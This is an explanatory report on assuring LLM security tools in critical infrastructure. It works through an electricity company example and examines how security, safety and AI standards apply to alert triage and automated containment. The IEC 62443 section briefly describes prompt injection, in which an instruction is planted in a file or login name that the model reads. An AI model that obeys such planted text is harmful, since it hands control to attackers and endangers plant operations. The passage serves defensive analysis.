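# Assuring language models used for cyber defence in high-stakes environments

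## What do language models do in cyber defence, and what does high assurance mean?

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computer networks, and finding and removing those who get in. Defenders first used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to explain unfamiliar commands and tidy up reports. As of late 2026, LLMs also sort security alerts, look for flaws in software and write the repairs, and some AI products respond to attacks without waiting for a person. A *defensive LLM tool* is any security product or service in which an LLM analyses, recommends or acts for the defender.

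Some defended networks run power stations, hospitals or military systems. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists energy, transportation, health care, finance and national security among the areas whose systems now incorporate AI. Parts of these sectors are *high-assurance environments*, where operators may use a system only after evidence has shown, to a stated level of confidence, that it will behave as required.

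That demand is hard for an LLM to meet because of how it produces text. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses its entire input to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, without checking the text against the facts. It usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same alert submitted twice can get two different verdicts. An operator can make the software always pick the most likely token, but small rounding differences between runs may still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

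*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls such systems nondeterministic. It uses "deterministic" only for models that follow strict rules and produce predictable outputs. According to the National Academies, generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour, and even expert users cannot always predict or explain what it does.

### The defensive tasks

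Most large organisations run a security operations centre, a team of analysts who watch the network. Their main tool is SIEM (security information and event management) software, which collects security records from many sources and raises an alert when a rule matches. *Alert triage* is the first look at each alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a choice between closing the alert and escalating it for deeper analysis. The choice is hard because engineers write the rules broadly, so a rule often correctly matches activity that looks suspicious but is legitimate in that particular network. An analyst can only find this out by checking the local context.

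Google sells an LLM agent that does this checking. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026), written by two Google executives, reports that the agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. These vendor figures measure volume and speed, not how many of the verdicts were right. Competitors are developing similar products. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) describes a preview product, released in November, that investigates alerts and proposes responses with supporting evidence.

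In *threat hunting*, analysts search stored records for intruders that no detection rule has caught. Google had an agent for this in preview in June 2026. A companion agent writes new detection rules. Ramsey and Chakravarty had it simulate a recent attack that spread through Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and run the simulated records against Google's existing rules. The rules flagged the middle of the attack but missed the initial entry and the final connection back to the attackers' servers.

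*Vulnerability discovery* means finding flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An older Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes two versions earlier. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that an agent built on the Gemini model found a flaw that had been in Chrome's code for more than 13 years. It could have let an attacker who had already taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

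*Patching*, the repair of such flaws, has not kept pace. Anthropic's Project Glasswing scans other people's software for flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings, of which 217 were marked "fixed". More may have been repaired, since somebody has to record each fix. Still, the gap shows that much of the work now falls on maintainers, who must decide whether each report is real and then write, test and ship a change. By VulnCheck's account, the maintainers of curl, a common data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Google has developed CodeMender, an LLM agent that also drafts the repair. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), Joyce told a committee of the US House of Representatives that such agents generate patches, validate them and apply them directly to software libraries.

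*Incident response* covers what defenders do once they believe an attack is under way. The first step is usually *containment*, which means cutting a machine off from the network, disabling an account or blocking an address. Google's product for this, also in preview in June 2026, joins LLM agents to playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that an organisation writes in advance. The agents gather the evidence and reason about the alert, while the playbook determines the steps. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes cooperating agents in the working 5G core of a large telecoms operator, the central system that its mobile traffic passes through. The article credits the agents with a 40% cut in the average times to detect and respond to an attack, which is again a measure of speed.

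### Three levels of authority

How much evidence a tool needs depends heavily on what it may do by itself. At the lowest level the tool *advises*, so an error does harm only if the analyst believes it. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, each investigation by Google's agent ends in a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps. A person reads these and decides what to do. The earliest uses of LLMs in security centres were less structured. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a ten-month field study of 45 analysts with access to GPT-4. They sent it 3,090 queries, most often to understand a command (31%).

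One level up, the tool *acts after approval*, which means it prepares the action in full and a person releases it. CodeMender worked this way at its launch. Google DeepMind (2025) said that human researchers reviewed every patch before it went to the software's maintainers. Eight months later, Joyce referred to removing "the human bottleneck".

At the top level, the tool *acts alone*. In July 2026 the security firm Blackpoint Cyber released an AI agent that contains what it rates as high-confidence threats to user accounts in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace (SecurityInfoWatch, *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response*, 2026). Vendors see defence moving this way. TechRadar quoted Francis deSouza of Google Cloud describing a shift from defence led by people to "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans".

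The levels apply to individual actions, so one product can operate at several levels at once. If an organisation has set its system to close alerts when the tool gives a verdict of "false positive", which Google offers as a feature, the tool is acting alone, even though its verdict looks like advice. Nobody may ever look at the closed alerts again.

### An electricity company

In a hypothetical electricity company, existing SIEM rules raise 2,000 alerts a day. Of these, 20 come from real attacks and 1,980 from legitimate activity, so the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real attacks, is 1%. An LLM reads every alert, escalates some to the analysts and closes the rest without needing approval. For each alert it escalates, it also proposes a containment action, such as isolating the machine concerned, and an analyst decides whether to carry it out.

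These numbers are milder than those in a big security centre. Tsegai and colleagues describe tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction lead back to a confirmed compromise.

### Assurance and its vocabulary

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system meets its requirements, based on evidence that others can inspect. The company's analysts may have come to trust the tool after six good months, and they may be right to, but their trust alone does not provide assurance because an outsider cannot examine it.

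The evidence comes from two kinds of checking. *Verification* means checking whether a system, or a single output, meets its specification. Suppose the company specifies that the tool must never propose isolating a machine on a list of protected equipment. A tester can run thousands of alerts through the tool and compare each proposal with the list. *Validation* means checking whether the specification and the system meet the actual need in the setting where the system is used. If the list leaves out a laptop that the engineers bought last month to reconfigure equipment in substations, the tool can pass verification and still propose isolating a machine that the company cannot spare.

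*Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or system meets a named standard. Its usefulness depends on how relevant the standard's requirements are. For example, a certificate for a product's encryption and access controls may not cover the judgement of the LLM inside it.

A high score on past alerts doesn't settle the question. At the electricity company, a tool that closed all 2,000 alerts unread would be right about 1,980 of them, making it 99% accurate, but it would miss every attack.

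A real tool that is right 99.5% of the time would make ten errors a day. If all ten are false alarms that it escalated, the company loses five hours of analysts' time, at half an hour per alert. If all ten are attacks that it closed, the company misses half of the day's attacks, even though the tool's accuracy is the same.

An average error rate also predicts future performance only if future cases resemble past ones, and attackers deliberately change their behaviour. An attacker who finds one kind of activity that the tool reliably dismisses will keep using it, so a weakness that appeared in one in a thousand test cases can account for every case that matters. Older security software had weaknesses too, but engineers could read its rules. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the same House hearing that models fail in probabilistic, hard-to-predict ways that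 traditional security methods were never designed to handle. Assurance therefore needs a narrower and more demanding claim than an average, namely that errors of a named kind stay below a stated rate under stated conditions, with evidence for each part.

### Why a plant is different from an office

The electricity company's office computers handle email, billing and payroll. Its other computers are *operational technology* (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment such as turbines, valves and breakers. Engineers commonly picture all these computers as a stack of layers called the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and colleagues developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. Security specialists later used the model to plan where to put barriers, and added the buffer zone at level 3.5.

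| Level | What it holds | At the electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Email, billing, office laptops |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone between business and plant | Servers that pass data across, so that no office machine connects directly to the plant |
| 3 | Site operations | The database of past measurements, engineers' workstations |
| 2 | Supervisory control | The screens from which operators watch and command the grid |
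| 1 | Basic control | Controllers, and relays that trip a breaker when they sense a fault |
| 0 | Physical equipment | Breakers, transformers, sensors |

The lower a computer is in the table, the more directly its output affects machinery and electric current. The consequences of disconnecting it change as well. When the company isolates an office laptop at level 4 on a false suspicion of intrusion, an employee loses an afternoon of work. Isolation is a common first response in ordinary security work because it stops a real intruder from spreading and does little harm if there was no intruder.

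At level 2, the same move leaves the turbine turning and current flowing, but operators can no longer see a line overloading or open a breaker from the control room. At level 1, the result depends on how engineers set up the equipment. A controller that loses contact with its neighbours may keep following its last instruction, which works until conditions change, or it may shut the equipment down. Either way, an action meant to protect the grid has disturbed it, and customers may lose power even without an attack. The National Academies note that defensive work is harder to speed up than attack partly because defenders have to act carefully to avoid unintended consequences.

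An LLM that reads an alert may not have any of this information. Without it, a server at level 2 may look much like one at level 4, with a name, an address and a suspicious login. Legitimate plant work can also look like sabotage. For example, an engineer might load new instructions into a controller at three in the morning because demand is lowest then.

So the company faces two serious errors. One is a missed attack: the tool closes one of the 20 real alerts, no analyst sees it, and the intruder has time to move down the layers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an experimental study of LLM triage, calls this the most expensive error in security. The other is the needless isolation of a working system. This happens when the tool mistakes one of the 1,980 alerts caused by legitimate activity for an attack, or spots a real attack but names the wrong machine, and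 the analyst approves the isolation. In a plant, this error can do as much harm as a missed attack, so the study's ranking suits an office network better.

Either error is easy to eliminate by itself. The company could escalate all 2,000 alerts and miss nothing, but that would leave it with the workload it bought the tool to remove. It could also prevent wrongful isolation by forbidding isolation, but every intruder would then stay connected.

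## What do existing security and safety standards demand of a defensive tool?

The electricity company must show that missed attacks and needless isolations are both acceptably rare. Buyers and operators of critical software normally rely on published standards for this kind of proof, but engineers wrote the main ones for conventional software. Some standards set requirements for a product, some for how an organisation runs its systems, and some for keeping machinery safe when something fails.

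The evidence these standards call for is meaningful only if the software meets four conditions. Somebody must be able to specify completely what it should do in every relevant case. It must behave in service as it did in the test. An assessor must be able to follow each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it, which engineers call *traceability*. The version in service must be the assessed version. All four conditions are harder to meet with an LLM, though some standards depend on one of them much more than on the others.

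### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the main international standard for certifying the security of IT products. An evaluation starts from a *security target*, in which the developer describes one version of the product, the threats it counters, the conditions it relies on, its security functions and the evidence the developer will supply. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. Buyers who want the same kind of product can write a *protection profile*, a template of requirements for, say, all firewalls. Developers base their security targets on the template, so buyers can compare certificates.

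The *evaluation assurance levels*, EAL1 to EAL7, set how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product. At EAL1 it mainly tests the product's functions against their description. At EAL4 the developer also provides the design and the source code. At EAL7 the developer must provide mathematical descriptions of the design and proofs that they agree with the security rules. A higher level means stronger evidence for the functions in the security target, but it doesn't mean that the product has more functions.

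Laboratories grade resistance to attack on a separate scale called AVA_VAN. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) uses levels 2 and 3 of this scale to define tamper-resistant chips. The grade concerns flaws in the product that an attacker could exploit, so a tool with a good grade might still misread an ordinary alert.

The complete specification is the hardest part for an LLM. The developer of a firewall can write that it drops all traffic to any port the administrator has not opened, and the laboratory can test that. Common Criteria has a requirement for products that recognise attacks, but it leaves the developer to list the events that count as signs of one. Companies buy LLM triage tools for the alerts that no such list settles. If the security target said "the tool escalates every real attack", the laboratory would have no agreed way to decide which alerts were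 real attacks, and a single miss would fail the product.

Having the laboratory evaluate only the login, the encryption and the audit log is much easier than having it evaluate the LLM's verdicts too. Even if the verdicts were included, the source code wouldn't help the laboratory much, because the code that runs an LLM is a fairly short program for multiplying numbers. How the model handles an alert depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, and an evaluator cannot read a triage rule from them.

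A certificate also covers only one version of a product. A developer that changes the product can file an analysis of the change, and the authority then decides whether the certificate carries over or the laboratory has to repeat some of its work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised the EU's rules on this procedure, which is called assurance continuity. The procedure works well when a developer can show that a change to one module doesn't affect the others. It suits language models less well, because new weights can change a model's verdict on any alert.

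### The Cyber Resilience Act

Common Criteria certification is mostly voluntary or required by particular buyers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, binds the makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. They must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, design it to meet a list of essential requirements, and show that it meets the law through a *conformity assessment*. The product's category determines who carries out this assessment.

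| Category | Examples | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software | The manufacturer may do it alone |
| Important, class I | SIEM systems, antivirus software, password managers | The manufacturer may do it alone if it fully applies a recognised European standard, specification or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | Always an outside body |
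| Critical | Smart meter gateways, smartcards | An outside body, or a compulsory European certificate if the Commission decides to require one |

The outside body is usually a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It either examines the product's design documents and samples of the product, or audits the manufacturer's quality system for design, testing and vulnerability handling. Makers of open-source products in the two important classes may assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation.

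The two important classes may differ little in practice at first. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not recognised a standard under the Act for any category by 27 July 2026. Until it does so for SIEMs, a SIEM maker has no standard to apply, so unless a common specification or a suitable certification scheme covers its product, it has to go to an outside body as a firewall maker does.

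#### Where an LLM add-on falls

A product's category depends on its *core functionality*. The draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) defines this as the main features and technical capabilities without which the product could not meet its intended purpose. The final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but authorities and notified bodies will probably look to it, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, which covers the final text, gives the same basic rule that a product has one core functionality and ancillary functions do not change its class.

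If the manufacturer of a SIEM builds an LLM into it, the product is still a SIEM and still in class I. The assessment must cover the whole product, including the LLM, but an outside body might not have to carry it out. The draft guidance gives the example of a router, a class I product, with a built-in firewall that would be class II if sold separately. The manufacturer may assess the whole product itself if it applies a recognised standard for routers and takes additional measures against the firewall's risks. By the same reasoning, once a SIEM standard exists, a SIEM whose LLM closes alerts could reach the market without anyone outside the company examining the LLM.

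The electricity company's tool is a separate product that reads alerts from an existing SIEM. The European Commission's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) defines a SIEM as a product that collects data from multiple sources, analyses and correlates it, and presents it as actionable information for security purposes. A triage tool that pulls its own records from across the network before giving a verdict comes close to that definition. A tool that only reads what the SIEM sends it probably belongs in the default category, where the manufacturer can always assess it without an outside assessor.

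The categories may treat tools that respond to attacks inconsistently. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software can often do what a SIEM does and can also carry out the response. The European Commission generally keeps it out of the SIEM category because its core functionality is different, and no other category obviously covers it. Intrusion prevention systems, which detect intruders and actively respond to them, are in class II and so need an outside assessment. A SOAR tool that disconnects machines in response to another product's alerts may not need one, even though a control room that loses its connection suffers the same harm in both cases. The draft guidance bars manufacturers from exaggerating or downplaying a function to escape the stricter procedures, but the gap remains even when they describe their products honestly.

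Some tools may fall entirely outside the Act. It covers remote processing only if the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. If a triage tool sends each alert to another company's general-purpose LLM, the model therefore seems to fall outside the product, although the manufacturer must still address the risks of relying on it. For software that customers use as a cloud service, as many defensive LLM tools are, the Act's preamble refers to a different law, the NIS 2 Directive.

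#### What the manufacturer must show, and when

The technical file must contain the intended purpose, the relevant software versions, the architecture, the risk assessment and reports of the tests against the essential requirements. Those requirements cover areas such as known vulnerabilities, secure default settings, access control and the recording of internal activity. None of them specifies how accurate a product's verdicts must be. The Act leaves accuracy and robustness to the EU AI Act, and only for systems that law classes as high-risk.

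A product must minimise its own negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This requirement is relevant to needless isolation, because a tool that disconnects a healthy control-room server has had such an impact, and its manufacturer should have considered that possibility in the risk assessment. Missed attacks are covered only by the general duty to ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity, based on the risks.

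The Act distinguishes ordinary updates from *substantial modifications*, after which the law treats the product as new. The draft guidance gives the example of a dashboard that at first only displays data from machines and is substantially modified when it gains the ability to adjust and restart them. An update that let the electricity company's tool isolate machines without an analyst's approval seems to be a substantial modification too. The manufacturer can avoid a new assessment if its original one already covered the future change, with safeguards such as an operator override. A replacement model that performs the same task is harder to classify. The classification depends on whether the model brings new or greater cybersecurity risks, which the manufacturer may not know until it has tested the model extensively.

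Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The rules on notified bodies have applied since 11 June 2026, and the reporting duties since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products already on sale. The other requirements apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date, so the company's current tool could stay in service for years without any conformity assessment.

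### Authorisation to operate under NIST SP 800-53

Even a well-made product can fail if an organisation runs it badly. US federal agencies address this with SP 800-53, a catalogue of about a thousand security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency first rates the harm a system failure could cause as low, moderate or high. It then selects and implements controls to match, and has an assessor examine them. A senior official reads the security plan, the assessor's findings and the list of unresolved weaknesses, and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official grants an *authorisation to operate*.

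A privately owned electricity company has no general duty to go through this process, though it may use the catalogue. The Tennessee Valley Authority must, because it is a utility owned by the federal government.

This is probably the easiest of these regimes for an LLM to pass, because it relies on a named official's judgement rather than a fixed threshold. The official may accept a tool with a known error rate if other controls limit the damage. Some controls suit defensive tools quite well. Under the one on automated responses to suspicious events, the organisation defines in advance the least disruptive actions that the system may take. The electricity company could, for example, let the system suspend one account on an office computer but never isolate a machine at level 2 or below.

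An assessor's findings are harder to generalise for an LLM than for a conventional control. An assessor can check that an account locks after five wrong passwords by trying it, and it will lock in the same way next month. If an assessor submits an alert to an LLM and gets the right verdict, the LLM may still misjudge the next alert, or the same alert submitted again. The catalogue also requires the agency to keep a record of its approved configuration and analyse the security impact of a change before making it, which the agency cannot do if the vendor replaces a hosted model without notice. North American grid operators have a comparable duty under a separate standard, NERC CIP-010. NIST is drafting AI-specific additions to the catalogue, but the existing controls already give an agency good reason to insist on a fixed model version in the contract.

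### IEC 62443 and the attacker's skill

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant owners, service providers and product makers. The owner divides the plant into *zones* (groups of equipment that need the same protection) and *conduits* (the communication paths between them). The owner chooses a target security level from 1 to 4 for each zone, then compares it with what the products can support and what the installed system achieves. The evidence consists of the zone drawings, the risk assessment behind the targets, and tests of functions such as authentication, restricted data flow and timely response to events.

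The electricity company might put its control room in a zone with a target of 3. Its LLM tool reads alerts on the business side, at level 4 of the Purdue model. Sending alerts out of the plant is fairly harmless. If the company later wants the tool to isolate plant machines, it has to open a path for commands to enter the plant through the barriers it built to keep attackers out. The standard also requires that security measures not harm essential functions, which keep the plant safe, available and under control, unless a risk assessment supports it. This is the most directly useful rule on needless isolation in any of the security standards here.

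The levels describe how capable an attacker the zone should withstand. Level 2 means a deliberate attacker with simple means and generic skills, and level 4 means one with sophisticated means, large resources and knowledge of control systems. The scale depends on stronger defences taking more skill to defeat, which may not be true of an LLM. An attacker can write an instruction in plain English as a file name or login name that ends up in the records the model reads (*prompt injection*). If the tool follows the instruction, an attacker with ordinary skills has defeated it, however strong its authentication is.

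A second difficulty is that the standard's requirements mostly describe repeatable behaviour, where a function either works or doesn't. Under the standard, owners should be able to verify that security functions work as intended. They can verify that the tool receives alerts, records its actions and stays within its permissions, but the security levels don't help them decide whether missing one attack in 20 is acceptable.

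### IEC 61508 and the probability of failure

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a turbine that spins too fast. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The security levels in IEC 62443 also run from 1 to 4, but the two scales measure different things, so a level on one does not correspond to the same level on the other.

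| Level | IEC 62443: attacker to withstand | IEC 61508: chance of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | IEC 61508: dangerous failures for a function in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | Deliberate, simple means, generic skills | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
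| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, control-system skills | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, control-system skills | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The third column applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, like most emergency shutdowns. The fourth applies to functions that have to act more often.

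The electricity company's tool has to recognise 20 real attacks a day, so it would belong in the fourth column. If the company treated every missed attack as a dangerous failure, the tool could miss only one attack in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, at the loosest limit of SIL 1. About 83,000 real attacks would occur in that time. A tool that missed only 1% of attacks, which would be a very good result, would miss one every five days.

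The comparison is too harsh in one way, because a missed alert does not by itself damage a turbine. The intruder still has to get through the other layers, and the overspeed shutdown still works. But it does show why nobody should give an LLM a safety function just because it scored well on a test. The company should keep the safety functions in separate conventional equipment and show that the LLM tool cannot interfere with them. Under IEC 61508, if one system performs both safety and other functions, engineers must treat all of it as safety-related unless they can show that the two are sufficiently independent. The company cannot easily show this if the tool has permission to disconnect the controller that shuts down the turbine.

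Engineers calculate the probability bands only for hardware, whose parts wear out at random. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and it fails every time the same conditions arise, so the standard prescribes development and testing methods that become stricter with each level. At SIL 3 and 4, for instance, it highly recommends tracing safety requirements forward into the software requirements and design. The 2010 edition also has an entry for using AI to correct faults, which it marks as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards.

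A developer can follow these methods for the ordinary code around an LLM, but the tracing stops at the model itself because no programmer derived its weights from a design document. The developer could try to compensate by measuring the failure rate directly. However, showing that the rate falls within the bands would take a very large number of representative trials, and the result would hold only if attackers kept behaving as they did during the trials.

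### DO-330 and errors that nobody would notice

None of these standards directly addresses a tool that replaces a human check. Aviation has one that does, DO-330, which regulators use alongside the rules for airborne software. Electricity companies have no legal duty to follow it, but its way of classifying tools fits defensive LLM tools well.

A developer of aircraft software must *qualify* a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The amount of evidence required depends on what an error could do. A tool that writes code for the aircraft could introduce an error into the product. For the most critical software, such a tool needs the highest of five qualification levels, which means developing it about as rigorously as the aircraft software itself. A tool that only checks code could miss an error but cannot insert one, so the lowest level is enough.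 For the more critical software, the requirement rises one level if the developer also uses the tool's result to justify skipping other checks.

LLM patching tools belong with code-writing tools, because a bad patch becomes part of the software it was meant to repair. Triage tools belong with checking tools. DO-330 would treat the electricity company's tool differently for each of its two jobs. An analyst reviews each containment action the tool proposes, so it would need no qualification for that job, provided the analyst verifies the proposal rather than approving it automatically. Closing alerts does need evidence, because nobody reviews the result and the company has also used the tool's verdicts as a reason to stop reading those alerts.

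To qualify a tool, its user writes down what it must do in its actual setting, tests it against those requirements and keeps records of the exact version. The aim is for the tool to give at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the airborne software rules, allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, meaning those that return the same output for the same input in the same environment. An LLM with its random choices switched off comes close to meeting this condition. Its mistakes would then be easier to reproduce, but it could still miss attacks. The company would also have to measure how well its analysts did before the tool arrived, so that it has a baseline for comparison.

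### Do LLMs breach traceability duties in security law?

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) argues that LLMs cannot meet the cybersecurity obligations in EU law. It argues that good security practice requires developers to understand every component of a system and what it may do, because auditors and investigators cannot otherwise examine the system. LLMs are largely black boxes that sometimes give false answers, but the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act demand precision. The paper concludes that LLMs cannot replace existing systems where a manufacturer has to comply with those requirements. It adds that LLMs have trouble with "basic traceability obligations".

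The traceability claim is the weakest part of Ludvigsen's argument. Ludvigsen does not tie it to any provision, and extends it to symbolic AI, even though symbolic AI follows explicit rules and the same paper recommends it as fully predictable. A duty that excluded symbolic AI too would also exclude much of the security software that companies have used for decades.

One reply is that these duties fall on the whole system. The Act regulates manufacturers and their products. Its closest equivalent to a traceability duty for a running product is the requirement to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data, services and functions and any changes to them. Ordinary code around the LLM can do this by storing the alert, the model version, the model's answer, the action that followed and the name of the analyst who approved it. The draft guidance supports this reading,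 since it has notified bodies check the product as a whole. Ludvigsen also lists secondary systems around the LLM among the solutions, which concedes much of the reply.

The objection about false answers is more serious. Ludvigsen considers an error rate above a couple of percent unacceptable in any environment with thousands of queries a second. Even at the electricity company's much lower volume, a 2% rate would mean 40 errors a day, twice the number of real attacks. This is sound engineering advice, but it does not establish a breach of the Act, which sets no such limit and requires security appropriate to the risk. Ludvigsen also described the use of LLMs in deployed security as only theoretical, but products that use them are now on the market.

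The reply therefore answers the legal claim, at least for the Cyber Resilience Act, but it would be less convincing to an investigator. Suppose the company discovers an intruder and finds that the tool closed the relevant alert three weeks earlier. The log will contain the time, the model version and the model's stated reason. The model generated that reason by the same process as the verdict, and it may not match what actually produced the verdict. Running the model on the alert again may give a different answer.

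Under IEC 61508 the reply works only if some conventional part of the system enforces the requirement. The company can do this for its list of protected equipment with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any proposal to isolate a listed machine. An assessor can then trace the rule to those lines and to the test that exercises them, whatever the LLM does. The company has no such part for the alerts that the LLM closes. The LLM's decision is final, and nobody could identify the wrong closures from a log, even a complete one.

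## What do rules and guidance written for AI add?

The general standards give the electricity company no way to check the alerts that its tool closes and nobody reads. Governments and standards bodies have also written documents specifically about AI, but most of these mainly explain how to stop an attacker from stealing a model, tampering with its data or tricking it with a planted instruction. They give much less guidance on checking whether a well-protected tool gives the right verdicts.

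### Guidance for AI in industrial plants

The closest match to the company's situation is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, wrote the guidance with Australia's Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

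The agencies' firmest advice is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that operators might act on a *hallucination*, a plausible but false answer. They expect LLMs to be used mainly at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, possibly on data exported from the plant, with simpler predictive models nearer the machinery.

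The agencies want operators to test AI in stages. An operator starts on equipment built for testing, where rough simulations allow quick early trials. It then moves to more realistic systems outside live operation, with real hardware connected. At this stage, the electricity company might have engineers do routine maintenance on a spare substation controller to see whether the tool mistakes them for intruders. The AI enters the live plant only after "sufficient" testing in these earlier stages, and the agencies treat that step as further testing. They don't define "sufficient", so the company must decide how many alerts to try and how many wrong verdicts to tolerate.

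CISA and its partners advise operators to know what rates of false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of real events. At the electricity company, alerts about legitimate activity outnumber those about attacks by 99 to 1. If the tool wrongly escalated only 1% of them, it would raise about 20 false alarms a day, as many as there are real attacks.

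This advice is useful, but it sets no limit on errors. The agencies' worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, sets numerical targets for the benefits, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They also say it is an open question whether techniques for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for OT. The guidance is voluntary, so an operator that let an LLM make safety decisions would not break any rule by ignoring the guidance, but it might have trouble defending that choice after an accident.

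### When a security decision is also a safety decision

CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean protecting people and property from physical harm by machinery, and "security" to mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Triaging a security alert is therefore a security decision, and the warning about LLMs doesn't seem to cover the company's tool. In a plant, however, the same computers carry the information and control the machinery.

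Suppose the tool proposes isolating an operator's workstation at level 2 after a suspicious login, and a security analyst approves. It is a hot afternoon, and the operator was about to move some of the load off an overloaded power line. The operator now has to phone someone at a substation instead. Meanwhile the line heats up and sags, and it could touch a tree and start a fire, a physical safety risk that the analyst didn't consider because they were thinking only about the intruder.

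A missed attack can have the same effect. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Anyone who closes an alert from such a controller is implicitly judging that the emergency shutdown will still work.

The agencies do not say where security decisions end and safety decisions begin. They list autonomous defence of office and plant systems among the examples at the business levels, but elsewhere they advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. The company should probably classify each decision by what happens if it is wrong. It could then let the tool close alerts from office laptops by itself, but not alerts from safety controllers or the relays that trip breakers. Somebody who knows the state of the grid, not only a security analyst, would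 approve any isolation at level 2 or below.

In their advice on network design, the agencies prefer that operators push data out of the plant to the AI without giving it permanent access back in. This makes it hard to set up automatic isolation of plant machines, as do the zones and conduits of IEC 62443.

### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that organisations can use to plan their security, such as having incidents categorised and prioritised. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), preliminary draft IR 8596, adapts the list to AI. Its advice has three parts: "Secure" for protecting AI systems, "Defend" for using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" for resisting attackers who use AI. Each part gives every outcome a priority from 1 to 3 and often adds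 AI-specific advice.

Defend is the part that applies to tools like the electricity company's. It suggests using AI for triage and for recommending containment steps, with several conditions:

- People check the AI's outputs, and confidence thresholds indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on.
- A person or a policy-based check approves any network change that the AI initiates.
- Analysts compare the AI's estimates of how far an incident has spread with ground truth, meaning facts established independently of the AI.
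- Developers test prompts and simulate attacks on the model, and block deployment if safety or quality drops.
- The organisation decides in advance what would make it roll back an AI component.

The company could meet all of these conditions and still not know how many attacks its tool misses. The entry on thresholds, for example, doesn't explain how to choose one or how to find out whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. Another entry advises organisations to flag misclassified incidents early and escalate them to human analysts, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, which is unlikely if the tool has closed the alert. The priorities are also of limited help, since Megas and colleagues describe setting them as subjective.

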